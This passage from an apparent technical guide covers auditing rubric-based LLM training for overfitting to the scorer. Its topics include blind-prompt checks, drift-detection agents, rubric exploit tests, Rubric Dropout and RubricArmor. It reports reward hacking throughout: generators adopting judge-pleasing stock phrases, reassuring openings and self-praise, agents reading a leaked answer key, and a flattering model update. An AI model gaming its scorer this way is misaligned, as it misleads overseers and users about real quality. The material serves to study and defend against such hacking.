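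A scorer that ignores form may also ignore content, so the reverse test is necessary. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) includes both tests. One set of edits changes the wording of a scientific sentence but keeps its claim. Another changes how widely the claim applies but keeps the tone and formality similar. For the cough question, the first kind of edit might turn "see a doctor within three weeks" into "make an appointment with a doctor in the next three weeks", and the second might apply the advice only to smokers. A reliable scorer should give about the same mark after the first edit and detect the change in meaning after the second.

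These tests measure what the scorer rewards, but they can't determine whether a form is useful. To find out, a developer could give people the same content with and without the form and compare how quickly and accurately they use it. If headings help patients find the date by which to see a doctor, rewarding them is justified. If a confident tone raises the score but leaves patients no better informed, the generator is learning to imitate the style of good answers.

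An easier check is whether the generator uses the form where it fits. A table helps compare three treatments but doesn't help in a one-line reply. When OpenAI searched its training data for other creatures, it found that raccoons and pigeons had become tics too, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

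## How can an audit tell better text from text fitted to the scorer?

An audit can tell better text from text fitted to the scorer by changing the prompts and the scorer separately. The developer gives two sets of prompts to both the generator from before training and the generator from after it. One set comes from the training loop, and the other consists of blind prompts, which the developer has kept out of every round of generating, scoring, selecting and tuning. The training scorer and an independent scorer, such as a group of people or a model from another company, each grade all the answers.

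Let $q$ be the real improvement in quality and $m$ an extra gain that appears only on prompts the generator has practised on. Let $b$ be what the training scorer's biases add to the gain, and $b'$ what the independent scorer's biases add. If the parts simply add up, the four checks measure:

| | Training scorer | Independent scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the loop | $q+m+b$ | $q+m+b'$ |
| Blind prompts | $q+b$ | $q+b'$ |

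The difference between the rows is $m$, the gain from memorising prompts or their rubrics' criteria. The training scorer's bias raises the score in both rows and cancels out, so blind prompts with the same scorer can't reveal it. The difference between the columns, $b-b'$, reveals only the part of the bias that the two scorers don't share. If both overrate confident answers equally, all four checks agree but are too high.

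Scores from different scorers are rarely comparable, because one scorer may be stricter than another. A better measure is the win rate, which is how often each scorer prefers the new version's answer to the old one's. Win rates don't add up as neatly as the table suggests, but a large gap between the scorers' win rates still suggests that the text was fitted to one of them.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a rewrite made a document-review agent wrap every explanation in stock phrases that the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. Testing on blind cases with the same judge would probably have shown a similar rise.

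The study's best evidence of real improvement has the same weakness. The program used 81 of 100 contracts to improve the instructions and held back 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 and 10.5 on the 19. The similar gains are somewhat reassuring about memorisation, though the rise on the held-back set amounts to only two contracts. They are weak evidence about bias, because the same kind of judge graded both sets.

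### When the scorer fails on new prompts

A lower score on blind prompts may mean that the scorer is less accurate on unfamiliar questions, not that the generator has memorised something. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 18 judges to pick the right answer from pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The judges covered every combination of three open models, three training methods, and answers from either weaker or stronger generators.

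On competition mathematics problems, 17 of the 18 judges did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions used in their training. The average drop was about five percentage points and the largest was 10.2.

All nine judges trained on weaker generators' answers were also less accurate on stronger generators' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the stronger answers instead raised accuracy on them in all nine cases, so the drop can't be entirely due to stronger models' mistakes being harder to spot, though that may contribute. A generator in a training loop changes every round, so a fine-tuned scorer could go out of date while the loop is still running.

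These results apply to judges trained on particular questions. A judge that only follows written instructions has no such training, but developers can still fit the instructions too closely to a few examples. This probably happened with the code-quality judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, which did much worse outside its tuning set. However, people had labelled only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on those 15 had labelled the rest, so some of the disagreement may come from that model's labelling errors.

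To find out whether the scorer or the generator caused a gap between the rows, a developer can have people label a sample of answers to both sets of prompts. If the scorer's results match their labels equally often for both sets, the generator is the more likely cause.

### A blind-prompt check, step by step

1. Set the prompts aside before the first round. Draw them at random from the same source as the loop's prompts, and drop any that closely resemble a prompt in the loop.
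2. Keep them away from every decision that shapes the loop, including writing rubrics, tuning instructions and choosing when to stop training.
3. Generate one answer per prompt from the old version and one from the new, with the same settings. If readers will get the winner of a best-of-n selection, run that selection for both versions.
4. Hide which version wrote each answer and shuffle the order. If the judge is a model, show it each pair in both orders.
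5. Ask which answer is better overall, without showing the training rubric.
6. Check the facts separately, because a judge may prefer a fluent answer without noticing that it is wrong.
7. Retire the prompts once the results have influenced a decision.

The fifth step has the clearest experimental support. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the judges mostly preferred the trained model when they had the training rubric and the original model when they didn't. An audit that reused that rubric would therefore have approved the trained model.

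The full procedure is a recommendation, because experiments with language models have tested only parts of it. It applies the usual rules for fair experiments, and there is good reason to think those rules help.

### How many comparisons does it take?

If the new version is no better than the old one, it should win about 50% of comparisons. The number of comparisons needed to detect a true win rate of $p$ is about

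$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For $p=0.55$, the numerator is 0.980 + 0.418, or about 1.40. Dividing by 0.05 gives 28.0, and squaring that gives about 780.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
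| 70% | 47 |

A developer with 50 blind prompts can detect only a very large improvement. Most of the held-out sets in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* had between four and eight cases, and the paper acknowledges that they could detect little beyond gross failure.

The comparisons have to be independent. Asking three people about each of 260 prompts gives 780 verdicts, but people who read the same two answers tend to agree. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, the 780 verdicts carry about as much information as 390 independent ones. If a fifth of the pairs tie and the developer leaves them out, the developer also needs more prompts, about 980 for 780 usable comparisons.

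An audit needs even more comparisons if its judge is noisy. Yagubyan's judges went against their own majority verdict 13.6% of the time. If every verdict had that chance of flipping, a true win rate of 55% would be measured as 53.6%, and detecting it would take nearly 1,500 comparisons.

The same arithmetic explains why test prompts need to be retired. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a generator on 780 blind prompts and keeps the one with the highest win rate. Even if all 20 are only as good as the original, the best will win on about 53.3% of the prompts on average, provided their errors are independent. The developer would need fresh prompts to find out that the improvement was luck.

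### An invented audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has trained a medical generator for three rounds and compares it with the original on 800 prompts from the loop and 800 blind prompts. The table gives the new version's win rate, and there were no ties.

| | Training scorer | Independent scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the loop | 78% | 56% |
| Blind prompts | 74% | 52% |

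With either scorer, the win rate is four points lower on blind prompts. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about four points for the training scorer and five for the independent one, so there may be a little memorisation or none. Switching from the training scorer to the independent one lowers the win rate much more, by 22 points on the blind prompts. Most of what the generator learned evidently raises the win rate only with the training scorer.

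The independent scorer's 52% has a 95% margin of error of 3.5 points, so the new version could be slightly better or slightly worse than the old one. But the fact check found serious errors in 72 of the old version's 800 blind answers (9%) and 112 of the new version's 800 (14%), an increase that chance is unlikely to explain.

On at least 176 of the 800 blind prompts (22%), the training scorer chose the new answer and the independent scorer chose the old one. To find the cause, the developer reads 50 of these pairs and finds that 41 of the new answers open with a paragraph reassuring the patient. The developer then deletes such paragraphs from all the new answers and has both scorers grade them again. The new answers' win rate falls from 74% to 58% with the training scorer but stays at 52% with the independent scorer.

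The reassuring paragraph is therefore the main cause, but something else accounts for the remaining six points. The developer rejects the new version and picks new blind prompts for the next audit, because the current ones have now influenced a decision.

### What to log each round

A full audit is too expensive to run after every round, but a few cheap measurements can show when one is due.

| Measurement | How to take it | Reason for concern |
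|---|---|---|
| Candidates at the top mark | Their share, for each criterion | Near 100%, the criterion no longer separates candidates |
| Tie rate | Share of prompts with a tie for the highest score | More and more winners are random picks |
| Selection margin against noise | The winner's lead, divided by how much the difference between two scores varies when the scorer grades them again | The typical lead is no larger than the noise |
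| Candidate similarity | Overlap in claims as well as in words | Selection has little quality left to choose from |
| Style drift | Length, headings, hedges and stock phrases, compared with the first round | A feature is more common among winners than among all candidates, and spreads |
| Disagreement between scorers | How often an independent scorer picks a different winner, on a random sample | Disagreement rises while the training score rises |

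None of these numbers proves that anything is wrong. Every candidate may pass a criterion because they are all good, and answers may get longer because the prompts need it. No thresholds have been well tested either, so watching how each number changes is more useful than picking a limit in advance.

Two of the six resemble measurements from published training experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the disagreement between their training scorer and a stronger panel, and Wang and colleagues tracked how common a planted style was among high-scoring answers. The other four follow from the arithmetic of selection, but how well they warn of overfitting is mostly untested. Landesberg found that narrow leads were a poor guide to which prompts needed a second check, which is a reason not to rely on the margin alone.

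### Can a program find the drift in the logs?

Measuring style drift is easy if the developer knows which style to look for. Wang and colleagues built an agent to find the drift without being told the style, using a language model with tools for reading training logs and running calculations. The logs contain the training step, prompt, output, score and rubric, but not the clean score or any information about the planted bonus.

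The auditor first compares early outputs with late ones and guesses which feature has become more common. The auditor then measures that feature over time, narrows down when the change began and checks some high-scoring outputs. If the evidence supports none of the guesses, the audit ends without an alarm.

The researchers tested the agent on the six runs in which the generator had learned to exploit a planted bonus. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, and with simple monitors that checked three outputs from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The error is the distance between the estimated and reference onset, summed over the runs.

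| Method | Total error in steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 0 |
| Simple monitor | 217 over three runs | 3 |
| Simple monitor that also sees scores | 300 over three runs | 3 |

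The best version was off by 20 steps per run on average. The run with the format bonus accounted for 82 of the 120 steps of total error, and the feature spread so gradually in that run that its onset is debatable. The simple monitors judged each step separately, which makes a gradual change in style hard to notice.

A detector can also identify the onset fairly accurately but mistake its cause. In the run that rewarded self-praise on general instructions, Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus placed the onset only 12 steps late but attributed it to structured formatting. A developer who acted on that diagnosis would have corrected the wrong feature.

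This result is promising, but it comes from an easy version of the problem. Each run had one planted bias, and most were blatant. Five of the researchers labelled 120 answers from four of the runs for the strength of the planted feature, without knowing which stage of training each came from, and all five agreed on 85. Real drift may be subtler and involve several features at once.

All six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. An obvious first test would be to try it on the two runs in which the generator never found the bonus. The agent also worked on the logs of finished runs, where it could compare the beginning with the end. During training, it would have to recognise a style before that style had fully spread.

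### A warning from the generator's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second scorer. They call it the self-internalization gap, and it measures how differently the generator writes when it can see the rubric. At each check, the generator answers 300 test prompts with the rubric in its instructions, ten times per prompt. The same model then calculates how probable each answer is with the rubric and without it:

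$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of an answer, and the mean is over all answers. $\Delta$ is normally negative because the model was shown the rubric when it wrote the answers. A value of −0.20 means that a typical token is about 18% less probable without the rubric, and −0.05 means about 5%. The closer $\Delta$ is to zero, the more the generator writes as if it had been shown the rubric. $-\Delta$ estimates the KL divergence per token between writing with the rubric and writing without it.

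While the generator is learning what the rubrics ask for, $\Delta$ should rise towards zero. If the generator starts learning tricks that satisfy the scorer but have little to do with the rubrics, the rise should stop or reverse. In both runs with the weak scorer, $\Delta$ peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell, while the training score kept climbing almost to the end. In both runs with the strong scorer, $\Delta$ kept rising to the end.

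Within each run, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the reference panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. This is less informative than it looks, because any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will be strongly correlated.

The timing of the peak is a better test. In every run, the peak came within 100 steps of the panel's peak, but this is a loose standard for runs of about 450 steps. The same pattern appeared with the two larger generators, and the researchers ruled out longer answers as the explanation.

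A more serious limitation is that the gap can't detect harm from something the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong scorer, $\Delta$ gave no warning, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original model on most prompts. A developer can therefore use the gap to help decide when to stop training against a weak scorer, but still needs a comparison without the rubric. Computing the gap also requires access to the generator's probabilities, and a developer can only recognise a peak some time after it has passed.

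### Auditing the rubric before training

A developer can look for weaknesses in a rubric before any generator has learned to exploit them. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, audit general rubrics, which apply to many prompts, in four ways:

- whether each criterion is clear, checkable and about only one thing
- whether different judges, repeated gradings and reworded rubrics give similar scores
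- whether the rubric applies to the prompts and helps a judge predict which answers people prefer
- how easily an answer can score highly while violating the purpose of a criterion.

As an example of the last problem, they describe a rubric that requires "helpful, factual, and clear" answers. A judge using it might give a high score to a fluent reply that promises 60 days to return a product when the shop's policy allows 30.

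To measure this, one model writes an answer meant to exploit a criterion, a judge scores it, and a third model decides whether the answer is an exploit, without seeing the score. The verified fool rate is the share of attempts that succeed:

$$\text{VFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[J_i\ge\tau]\,V_i$$

$J_i$ is the judge's score for attempt $i$, $\tau$ is the threshold for a high score, and $V_i$ is 1 if the third model confirms the exploit and 0 otherwise. The bracket is 1 if $J_i$ reaches $\tau$ and 0 otherwise.

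Roy and colleagues compared six methods of producing rubrics. One method's rubrics led to the most agreement between judges, but another's were the hardest to exploit, and even those had a fool rate of 30%. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that a rubric is safe to train on, because the same answer may fool all the judges.

The researchers also tested two repairs. One keeps only the criteria on which the answers people preferred tend to score higher. It would drop a criterion about length, for instance, if people preferred the longer answer only half the time, even if that criterion separated many pairs of answers. This repair raised the judges' accuracy at predicting preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%.

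The other repair rewrites criteria that attackers have exploited, for example by capping the score or listing things the judge must not reward. It keeps a rewrite only if the fool rate falls and judges still agree about as well as before. This cut the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A fool rate of 36% still leaves many errors to exploit. The rate also depends on the attacker, which reads the rubric and deliberately looks for loopholes. A generator in training usually can't read the rubric, but it gets many thousands of attempts. The experiments tested judges, so they don't show how much a repaired rubric would improve a generator trained on it.

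### Rubrics that reward an impossible answer

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One task requires a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents contain no trials of preventing infection. A language model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on this point for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. An answer that stated 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while one explaining that the documents don't support a figure scored 36.

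In the test, a model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence, and an attacker writes an answer to exploit the rubric. A judge scores that answer and an honest one. A verifier then checks the attacker's answer against a certificate, which lists the claims that the evidence does and doesn't permit. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

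Rubrics from 11 language models were exploitable on between 8% and 26% of 150 tasks. On 45 harder tasks, chosen because most of a small group of models had already failed them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered their rates on the harder tasks from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36% and from 67% to 49%, but only the last drop was clearly larger than chance.

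All 45 attempts to exploit rubrics that followed the certificates failed. The verifier used the same certificates to decide what counted as a violation, which makes this result less impressive. The result does show that a rubric can handle these tasks, but a developer who already had a certificate for every prompt would have done most of the work of writing such a rubric.

The most important result for an audit is that the measured exploitation rate depends on the verifier. Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores and changed only the model that checked for violations. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two models also flagged all 15 attacks that Opus flagged, so requiring all three to agree would give 33.3%, while counting every attack flagged by at least one would give at least 75.6%.

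The experiment doesn't establish which model was right. In a separate check, human labels matched 38 of 40 verdicts, but some certificates and honest answers contained mistakes. An audit should therefore name its verifier and its rule for disagreements, and use the same ones each time, because a change from 30% to 20% means very little if the verifier also changed.

The results can also depend on which rubric the model writes. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 tasks, 27 tasks had some rubrics that the attacker could exploit and some that it couldn't. Auditing one rubric per prompt gives a fair estimate of the average rate of exploitation, but it doesn't show whether the next rubric the same model writes can be exploited.

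### What failed in production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes some failures that had little to do with the judge's preferences. In one, a program meant to improve a code-quality judge replaced its whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the surrounding software recorded a 3 out of 5 every time. On average, 3 was closer to the human scores than the judge's earlier scores had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program adopted the broken version. A person found the problem by inspection. Logging how often the software failed to read a score would have exposed it sooner.

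In another case, a bug labelled contracts that lacked required tax clauses as compliant. The agent had correctly flagged the missing clauses, so the program counted its answers as mistakes and deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. A second judge using the same labels would also have favoured the change. An independent scorer also needs independent reference answers, or at least a person who checks some of them.

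The study recommends adding a canary, a test case that no honest answer can pass. The idea came from an accident in which one contract case required the agent to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious violation. Agents that had found the answer key passed it, which exposed them. A canary takes little effort to add and can detect leaked answers however the agent got them, but it won't detect a style that suits the judge.

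The study reports that its automatic checks stopped 13 bad changes over about fifty rounds, six of them because the pass rate fell. That count includes the placeholder rubric, even though the study also says the program accepted it until a person intervened. The study did not compare the system with one that lacked the checks, so their overall benefit is uncertain.

Good measurements can also lead a developer to dismiss people who have noticed a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model excessively flattering. According to OpenAI, its evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. None of its standard pre-release tests measured flattery, so the testers' vague unease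 was better evidence than it seemed.

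## Which changes to the scoring loop reduce the problem?

When a generator overfits its scorer, a developer can change the rubric, the scorer or the length of training. Several of these changes have helped in experiments, but each addresses only some of the faults. For example, grading every answer five times reduces noise but does not correct a rubric that omits accuracy. Developers therefore benefit from identifying the fault before choosing a remedy.

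### Removing random criteria at each step

A fixed rubric is easy to exploit because a trick such as the neat bulleted summary that satisfies "well-organized" raises the reward at every training step. Rubric Dropout, a method by Yang and colleagues, makes this reward less dependable by removing a random part of each rubric at each step and calculating the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three criteria. The summary then adds nothing to the reward on steps where "well-organized" is missing. The method is named after dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

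The program must remove the same criteria for every answer to a prompt, because GRPO compares the answers with each other. For example, two identical answers to the cough question that both miss one essential criterion each score 0.74 on the full rubric. If the program removes the missed criterion for the first answer and the important criterion for the second, the first scores 2.9/2.9, or 1.0, and the second scores 2.2/3.2, or 0.69. GRPO would then reinforce one copy and discourage the other. Removing the same criterion for both gives them equal scores, as it should.

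Some algebra suggests why dropout might help. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $\delta_k$ be the difference between an answer's mark on it and the group's average mark. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the answer's lead over the group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

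With $f=0.5$, an answer that leads by 1 on only one criterion has an expected lead of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An answer that leads by 0.1 on each of ten criteria has the same expected lead, but a standard deviation of only 0.16. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition they don't claim to have established, that training therefore reinforces broad improvements more steadily than a single trick.

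The noise doesn't change the direction of training, though. In the earlier example where four answers differed only in voice, dropping the voice criterion half the time would remove the update from those steps and leave the others unchanged. An overrated voice would still spread, about half as fast.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. One medical rubric in the experiments had three criteria about how rare a childhood elbow injury becomes after about age five. If the program drops each with a probability of 50%, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, so at least one usually remains to reward the same statement. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops or keeps each group whole, so all three disappear about half the time.

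### Did dropout stop the decline?

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO, using 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the training scorer. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on 1,000 medical prompts from HealthBench-Hard and 368 science prompts from ResearchQA, all outside the training set. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the answers. Sonnet, which costs 20 times as much, supplied the reference score.

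Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's reference score on the medical test peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In science, the reference score fell much more steeply, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. The table gives the average reference score late in training, over steps 400 to 600.

| Generator and test | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
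|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping half the criteria gave the smallest model no gain in medicine, and the gap between its proxy and reference scores grew slightly. All the other dropout runs in the table did better than the run without dropout.

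The medical gains may still be due to chance. The researchers ran almost every setting only once, but they trained the 4B medical model with 50% dropout twice. The first run, shown in the table, scored 26.2. The second scored 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. This 3.1-point difference between runs with the same settings is larger than the 8B model's gain of about two points. The 8B medical model's results at other dropout rates were also uneven, with 28.5 at 40% and 27.7 at 60%.

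The science gains are more convincing, because some are larger and they appear at all three model sizes. At 8B, they were concentrated in criteria that require specific content. At step 600 without dropout, the reference scorer passed 52.4% of the criteria about limitations, compared with 64.8% when half the criteria were dropped.

Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six reported comparisons. However, the largest gain comes from comparing the second runs of the 4B medical model. In the first runs, ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

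Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the 8B model with 50% dropout fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without it. The advantage persisted when the researchers extended the 8B runs to two passes through the training prompts, so dropout did more than delay the decline by a few hundred steps.

Dropout also preserved some variety. Late in the science run without dropout, the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit. The generator's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its word choices are, averaged 0.295 over steps 300 to 600 of that run, compared with 0.347 with 50% dropout and 0.356 with Block Dropout. Dropout therefore kept the wording less predictable, but the answers may still have made the same points.

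POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria that separate the answers, scored 27.0 on the medical test, below the 28.2 without any intervention, and had the most false passes. Yang and colleagues suggest that POW3R concentrates the reward on the criteria the generator is learning to exploit. This explanation fits the earlier arithmetic on spreading tricks, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The researchers ran POW3R only once, in a simplified version without smoothing over time or category balancing, and the 1.2-point gap is much smaller than the difference between the two repeated runs.

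The experiments only weakly support the idea that a fixed rubric causes the decline. If a fixed rubric were the main cause, changing it at every step should have prevented most of the decline, but in science about three quarters remained. The scorer's errors probably account for much of what remained. GPT-4o-mini still graded every criterion, and late in training it wrongly passed 37.2% of the criteria on the medical test with 50% dropout, compared with 40.4% without dropout.

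Dropout may also work just by adding noise, which would make any trick slower to learn. The generator earned almost the same training reward on the full rubric with and without dropout, so dropout didn't slow training overall. A run that added a similar amount of random noise to the rewards would help distinguish between these explanations.

Dropout mainly addresses biases specific to particular criteria, and it may reduce the loss of variety. It adds almost no computation because the scorer already grades all the criteria in one call. It can't reward qualities the rubric omits, and it does little about a bias that raises the marks on every criterion.

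### Attacking the rubric before training

Another approach is to repair the rubric before using it to reward the generator. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks.

The RubricArmor system tests each rubric for such gaps. A language model drafts the rubric from the prompt, and an attacker then tries to write an answer that passes every criterion but fails the task. A verifier checks that the answer passes, and a quality judge, which isn't shown the rubric, checks that the defect is real and serious.

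If the attack succeeds, a repair agent revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score in 77.1% of cases, compared with 70.1% for the first versions and 74.0% for the method in *Chasing the Tail*, which refines rubrics by comparing strong answers. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when the attacker wrote an answer that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate flaw. The gain therefore seems to come from using a concrete answer with a confirmed defect. Longer rubrics don't explain it, since the average number of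 criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one group of tests.

The repaired rubrics also produced better generators. The team trained three small models on 2,000 real user prompts, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. The two exceptions were with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics led narrowly on raw win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. After a correction for length, RubricArmor led on AlpacaEval by 33.6% to 31.9%, and after a correction for style it led on Arena-Hard by 56.6% to 55.0%.

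The same model's average on HealthBench-Hard rose from 28.9 to 32.2, although the training prompts were not specifically medical. (The team scored this test differently from the Rubric Dropout experiment, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.)

These results show that the generators improved, but they are only indirect evidence about overfitting. The paper doesn't track proxy and reference scores through training, so the gap between them may have grown anyway. The evaluation judge, GPT-4.1, was also closely related to the training scorer, GPT-4.1-mini, and may share its preferences.

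RubricArmor addresses missing and vague criteria. It may also help a weak scorer a little, since a criterion that states the correct fact reduces the knowledge the scorer needs. The method takes several rounds of model calls for every prompt, but a developer runs them only once and can reuse the rubrics. It doesn't remove noise or bias from the scorer. It also depends on the quality judge, which by default is the same language model as the attacker, so a defect that this model can't recognise will remain after every round. The *ImpossibleRubrics* results, which changed greatly with the verifier, suggest that this dependence is serious.

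### Should the scorer change with the generator?

One response is to update the scorer or its rubrics along with the generator. A rubric that stays fixed during training, as in *Rubric Armor*, may separate early answers but not later ones. *RARE* (2026) found that, as training went on, all eight answers had at some point received full marks on more and more of the initial criteria.

When the scorer changes between rounds, scores from different rounds no longer measure the same thing. If the average rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the answers may have improved, or the scorer may now give higher scores to answers of the same quality. The loop needs an anchor, a source of information about quality other than the current scorer's marks.

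*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) uses a set of ranked answers as its anchor. A rubric writer reads the generator's current answers to a prompt and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria, which a fixed verifier then applies. The rubric writer is rewarded for criteria that divide the answers, based on the variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that meet a criterion.

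Swapping every yes and no would leave that reward unchanged, so a second reward trains the rubric writer to recognize which side is better. The verifier applies the new criteria to seven answers ranked in an existing dataset, and this reward is higher when the scores agree with the ranking.

With both rewards, the rubrics averaged 58.1% accuracy on six preference tests. Accuracy fell to 52.7% without the reward for dividing answers, but only to 56.9% without the ranking reward. The ranking reward added little in one phase of training, but it could matter more over many rounds, when small errors can accumulate.

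An 8B generator trained with these rubrics scored 64.3 on WritingBench, compared with 57.8 before training and 61.6 when trained with fixed rubrics from a much larger model. In a second round, an updated rubric writer improved the generator more than the old one did on all four writing and instruction benchmarks. Language models scored these benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect those models' biases.

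Tencent also deployed a model trained this way in WeChat Search. In a controlled test, users searched more, stayed longer and showed more positive behaviour, though the paper gives no figures. This is useful evidence from people, but they could have stayed longer because the answers were longer.

The ranked answers don't change, so they provide a stable but limited check on new criteria. As the generator's answers become less like those in the dataset, agreement with the ranking becomes weaker evidence that the new criteria are right. The verifier is also fixed, so it keeps its biases, and the rubric writer may learn to produce criteria that trigger them.

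*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) retrains the judge. One model, the Challenger, writes difficult tasks and another, the Solver, answers them. After each round, the judge trains on pairs of answers ranked by how the models produced them. The researchers assume that the Solver's answer is better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver trains to answer well. They also assume that solving a task in parts and combining the results gives a better answer than solving it in one attempt.

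The paper reports that this system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while earlier methods declined after two. The system also did better overall than a version with a frozen judge. However, the anchor is only an assumption about which answers are better, and it can be wrong for particular tasks.

The first kind of pair could even reinforce a bias. The Solver has been trained to score well with the judge, so if the judge overrates reassuring endings, more of the Solver's answers will have them. The judge then learns from pairs in which the answer with the reassuring ending is always labeled better. The second kind of pair may teach the judge to prefer longer answers, since an answer that combines several partial solutions will often be longer. The researchers chose this design to keep the judge's own scores out of its training labels, but its preferences can still enter through the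 Solver's style.

*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains a judge on scores from a copy of itself. The judge grades an answer and explains its verdicts, and the copy rates the explanation. After each step, the copy receives the judge's new parameters. This loop has no separate text generator, but the judge can overfit the copy in the same way.

When the copy rated explanations with yes-or-no marks, the same format as the judge's verdicts, the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698 while the judge's accuracy stayed at 73%. Training had made both the copy and the judge answer yes more often. When the copy gave a rating from 0 to 4 instead, the judge's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.7%. In both versions, the reward uses nothing from outside the loop. The only outside check is a set of 100 prompts with human-verified labels, which the researchers use to decide when to stop.

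Their comparison with a separate, larger checker supports self-training less than they suggest. The fixed 27-billion-parameter checker gave almost the same accuracy on difficult criteria as the changing copy (73.1% against 73.7%). It did better on two of the three other tests but much worse on HealthBench. Its results also declined far less by the end of training.

Many systems therefore keep part of the scorer fixed. *EvoLM* (2026) trains the rubric writer and the generator in turn but freezes the judge. Chen and colleagues also freeze the judge. *EvoRubric* (2026) keeps a fixed set of basic criteria alongside the changing ones.

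Changing the rubrics doesn't always help. In two sets of results from *EvoRubric*, fixed rubrics averaged 52.90 and 59.05, while a method that updated rubrics with an external model averaged 53.19 and 59.07. Updating can also require more calls to the judge. The similarly named *EvoRubrics* (2026) needs about 80 per training step, compared with 32 for fixed rubrics with the same number of answers.

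Updating the scorer is most useful when new answers differ in ways the old rubric misses. It can't correct an error that the anchor shares, and it makes the training score a worse measure of progress. A developer who updates the scorer should keep one reference scorer unchanged and use it only for comparing rounds.

### Stopping before the decline

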